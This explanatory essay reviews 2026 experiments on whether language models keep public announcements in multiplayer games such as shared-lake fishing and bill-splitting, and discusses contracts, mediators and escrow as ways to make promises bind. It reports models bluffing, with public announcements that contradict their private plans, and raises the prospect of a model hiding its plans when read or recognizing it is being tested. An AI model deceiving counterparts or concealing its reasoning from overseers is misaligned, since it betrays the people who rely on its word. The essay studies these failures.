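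*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would break a promise if doing so earned them more, using six games with three to five players. In one, fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch too much. In another, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. The others involve a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the players go, a task somebody must volunteer for, a shared fund, and a joint project whose success depends on whoever makes the least effort.

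The nine models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two versions of Qwen3. The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

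A player that ignored its own announcements would contradict them about 67% of the time overall. The researchers tested every possible announcement equally often, so such a player would contradict its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. GPT-5-mini's rate almost exactly matches this baseline. Most of the other models gave their announcements some weight, though often not much.

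Some of the deviations also benefited everyone. Suppose a lake collapses if three fishers catch more than nine fish in total. Two of them have each announced a catch of four, and the model, the third fisher, has supposedly announced two. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses and they get nothing. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake, but the study counts this as a lie. On average, models deviated 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm the group.

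Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to rate the models' explanations in 20,428 cases of deviation. About half did not mention the announcement, while 16% openly described breaking a promise or discussed the strategy behind it. The announcement was missing from 83% of GPT-5-mini's explanations and 19% of the larger Qwen3 model's. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflecting on their promises. That may be right, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and told the models to maximize their payout, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

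A more basic limitation is that the researchers assigned these promises to the models, including many that no sensible player would have made. The experiment therefore measures how much a model respects a commitment that someone attributes to it, and cannot show a model making a commitment and later abandoning it.

### Promises the models made themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this limitation. Groups of five models played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action in private. It then saw everyone's actions and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran each setup 20 times.

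The table shows how often models acted against their announcements when all five players were the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of those cases in which the model's announcement already contradicted its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| Going to the bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (over 99%) |
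| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteering | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Giving to a shared fund | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Working on a joint project | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

No model was simply honest or dishonest. Claude never broke an announcement about the joint project but broke most of its announcements about volunteering.

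Across all the games, about 79% of the breaches were already in the plan. These were bluffs, not illusory precommitments, although another player who believes a bluff may suffer just as much.

The other 21% were changes of mind. Nearly three-quarters of them came from GPT-5.2 in the bar, lake and volunteering games and from Claude in the volunteering game. The best choice in these games depends on what the other players do. A model may sincerely announce that it will volunteer, then switch when another player offers. These changes are the closest the study comes to illusory precommitment. Switching can be sensible for one player, but if every player reasons this way, nobody volunteers.

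The first round of the volunteering game shows how much players can lose when they break their promises. A volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, each player loses 5. Claude and Llama players both averaged −5 in that round, so none of their groups had a volunteer. The breach rates imply that 98% of the Llama players and 60% of the Claude players had said they would volunteer.

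The division into bluffs and changes of mind relies on what the models wrote. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action. The prompt also had separate questions about what each model planned to do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

### What the models learned over ten rounds

Some models broke fewer promises in later rounds. In the bill-splitting game, Claude broke all its promises in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each round after that. In the shared fund game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. But GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33% over the volunteering game, and Llama's hardly changed in the bar game.

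Greater honesty did not always mean greater cooperation. In the bill-splitting game, each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The Claude groups earned about 2 throughout, so they evidently kept ordering the expensive meal and only stopped saying they would do otherwise. In the shared-fund game, GPT-5.2 ended up with about 5, which is what players get if nobody contributes. Claude did cooperate more in that game as it became more honest, and its payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5 for full cooperation.

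Breaking announcements was not always harmful either. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements about the bill but still earned 2.99, because it kept announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one.

Cheap talk is the term for announcements that players can make or break without penalty. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts, economists have shown that it can still convey information when the parties' interests are close enough. They are close enough in the joint project, where each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If all five put in the maximum effort of 5, each earns 5, and a player who dropped to 4 would earn 4. Players in Claude's groups earned 5 in every round, and they kept their promises because nobody could gain by breaking them.

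### When different models meet

Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in the bill-splitting game. One Llama among four GPT-5.2 players earned 0.82 per round when it announced first, while the GPT players earned 2.37. Among four Claude players, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude players earned 2.62. Llama did no better when it announced last, after seeing the others' announcements.

A diner who orders the only cheap meal still pays a fifth of a large bill and ends up with a payoff of −1.8, compared with 2 for ordering the expensive meal like everyone else. The average payoffs are consistent with the other four always ordering the expensive meal and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

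Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the other players' announcements as real commitments and cooperated in response, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the fact that Llama breaks nearly all its own announcements when it plays with copies of itself. Llama might simply be more inclined to order the cheap meal. Running the game without announcements could help distinguish the two explanations.

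Which model earns more can also depend on the mix of players. Two Llamas among three GPT-5.2 players earned 2.85 more than the GPT players, though two Llamas among three Claude players still earned 2.70 less. In the bar game, one Claude among four Llamas earned up to 8.55 a round while the Llamas earned almost nothing. But Llama groups earn almost nothing in that game anyway, because they stay at home, so Claude's gain barely reduced their earnings. When one Claude joined four GPT-5.2 players to split the bill, the two models earned the same. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal.

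### What could make the promises bind

These experiments had no penalty for breaking an announcement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of changing that. It tested six language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both act selfishly. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the selfish one gets 3. Without any of the changes, all the models acted selfishly.

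Contracts and mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. Under a suitable contract, a player who acts selfishly has to pay a partner who cooperates. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, whatever the partner does. With a payment of 1.5, a player whose partner cooperates gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by acting selfishly. If the partner acts selfishly, the player gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by acting selfishly too.

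A mediator is an outside party that can choose on a player's behalf. Suppose that if both players hand over their decisions, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it acts selfishly for that player. A player then loses nothing by handing over the decision, and gains if the other does too. The mediator's plan is public, so neither player has to trust the other.

Repeated play helped much less when the models kept changing partners. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, these arrangements produced even more cooperation. The models mostly explained their cooperation by citing their own payoffs, which suggests that they would stop cooperating without the contract.

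Escrow could work here too, as it could for people who agree to share their luck. A diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 1.2 more of the bill, for a gain of 3.8. If everyone deposited 4 with an outsider and got it back only by ordering the cheap meal, switching would leave a diner 0.2 worse off. The outsider would need to see what each diner ordered.

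A promise can also depend on what the other side promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate achieves nothing, because the other player still does best by defecting. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that Adam Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. Each player commits to cooperate if the other makes a matching commitment. Neither can then gain by withdrawing their commitment, because the other would stop cooperating too.

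Such commitments are hard to write down, since each refers to the other. Two programs that each ran the other to predict it might never finish. They could instead cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but then a trivial difference would prevent a deal. Zhu and colleagues add that the players would have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical and may still leave them with incompatible commitments. Reading the code would be especially unhelpful with a language model, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers, and another party can't yet reliably tell from them whether the model will keep a promise.

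Zhu and colleagues avoid the circularity with a simpler procedure. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to them. If all the agents commit, the simulated environment makes them carry out the plan; otherwise, they all choose freely. The agents were programs that learned by trial and error, not language models, and each tried only to maximize its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to act selfishly when they had no agreement.

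In one game, whenever one player gained 2, the other lost 1, so no single round could benefit both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once also learned to take turns in this game, which gave each a net gain of 1 every two rounds. Without enforcement, the player who benefited first could have refused to let the other benefit next.

These agents learned when to accept a binding commitment, but because the environment enforced it, they did not learn to keep one they were free to break. The design of the commitment also mattered. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could only negotiate payments to each other ended up acting selfishly, although Tewolde and colleagues found payments very effective with language models.

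### Models that bargain for people

None of these experiments put a real person's money at stake, but people may want models to negotiate prices or contracts for them, and their choice of model could then affect what they pay. If Llama lost because it relied on other players' announcements, a person whose agent made the same mistake would lose money to people whose agents did not.

A model has no money of its own, so a fine or lost deposit for breaking a promise falls on the person or company using it. The penalty can influence the model only if its training or instructions make it protect its user's money. A human delegate can have their own reasons to stand firm, as Schelling advised, but a model's user might be able to change its instructions during the talks. The other side would need assurance that this couldn't happen.

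Guilt and shame may offer less protection with language models than they seem to have offered in the Zimbabwean sharing groups. The models in *CoopEval* all acted selfishly when they had no contract or future dealings to consider. However, the models in both of Shi and colleagues' studies had instructions to maximize their payoffs. A model with other instructions, or one trained to keep promises, might behave differently.

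Reputation works only if it stays attached to the party that earned it. The models in *When Agents Lie* had a record of who had cheated because the researchers included their earlier ratings in the next round's prompt. An operator could delete such a record or start a fresh copy of the model under another name, so it would make more sense to judge the operator, or a particular version of the model, than a single copy. Copies may also make the same mistake at the same time, as the first round of the volunteering game suggests. A mixed group of people would be less likely to rely on one another in the same way.

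Models have one clear advantage over human bargainers, since someone who wants to know whether a model will keep a promise could first run it many times in the same situation. Such a test comes closer than reading a person's face to the kind of prediction that would make it worthwhile to rescue the stranded traveler. Reading a model's private plans might also expose many bluffs, but it would miss changes of mind, and a model might stop writing such plans if it knew that somebody was reading them.

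A test is informative only about situations like the one it covers. Someone who had watched Claude work on the joint project would have badly misjudged how it handled its promises to volunteer. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model keeps its promise in all 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which would matter if thousands of copies were making deals. The model might also recognize that it is being tested. A single paragraph of instructions changed how GPT-6.1 Sol handled its promises, so test results may no longer apply if the operator later rewrites the prompt.
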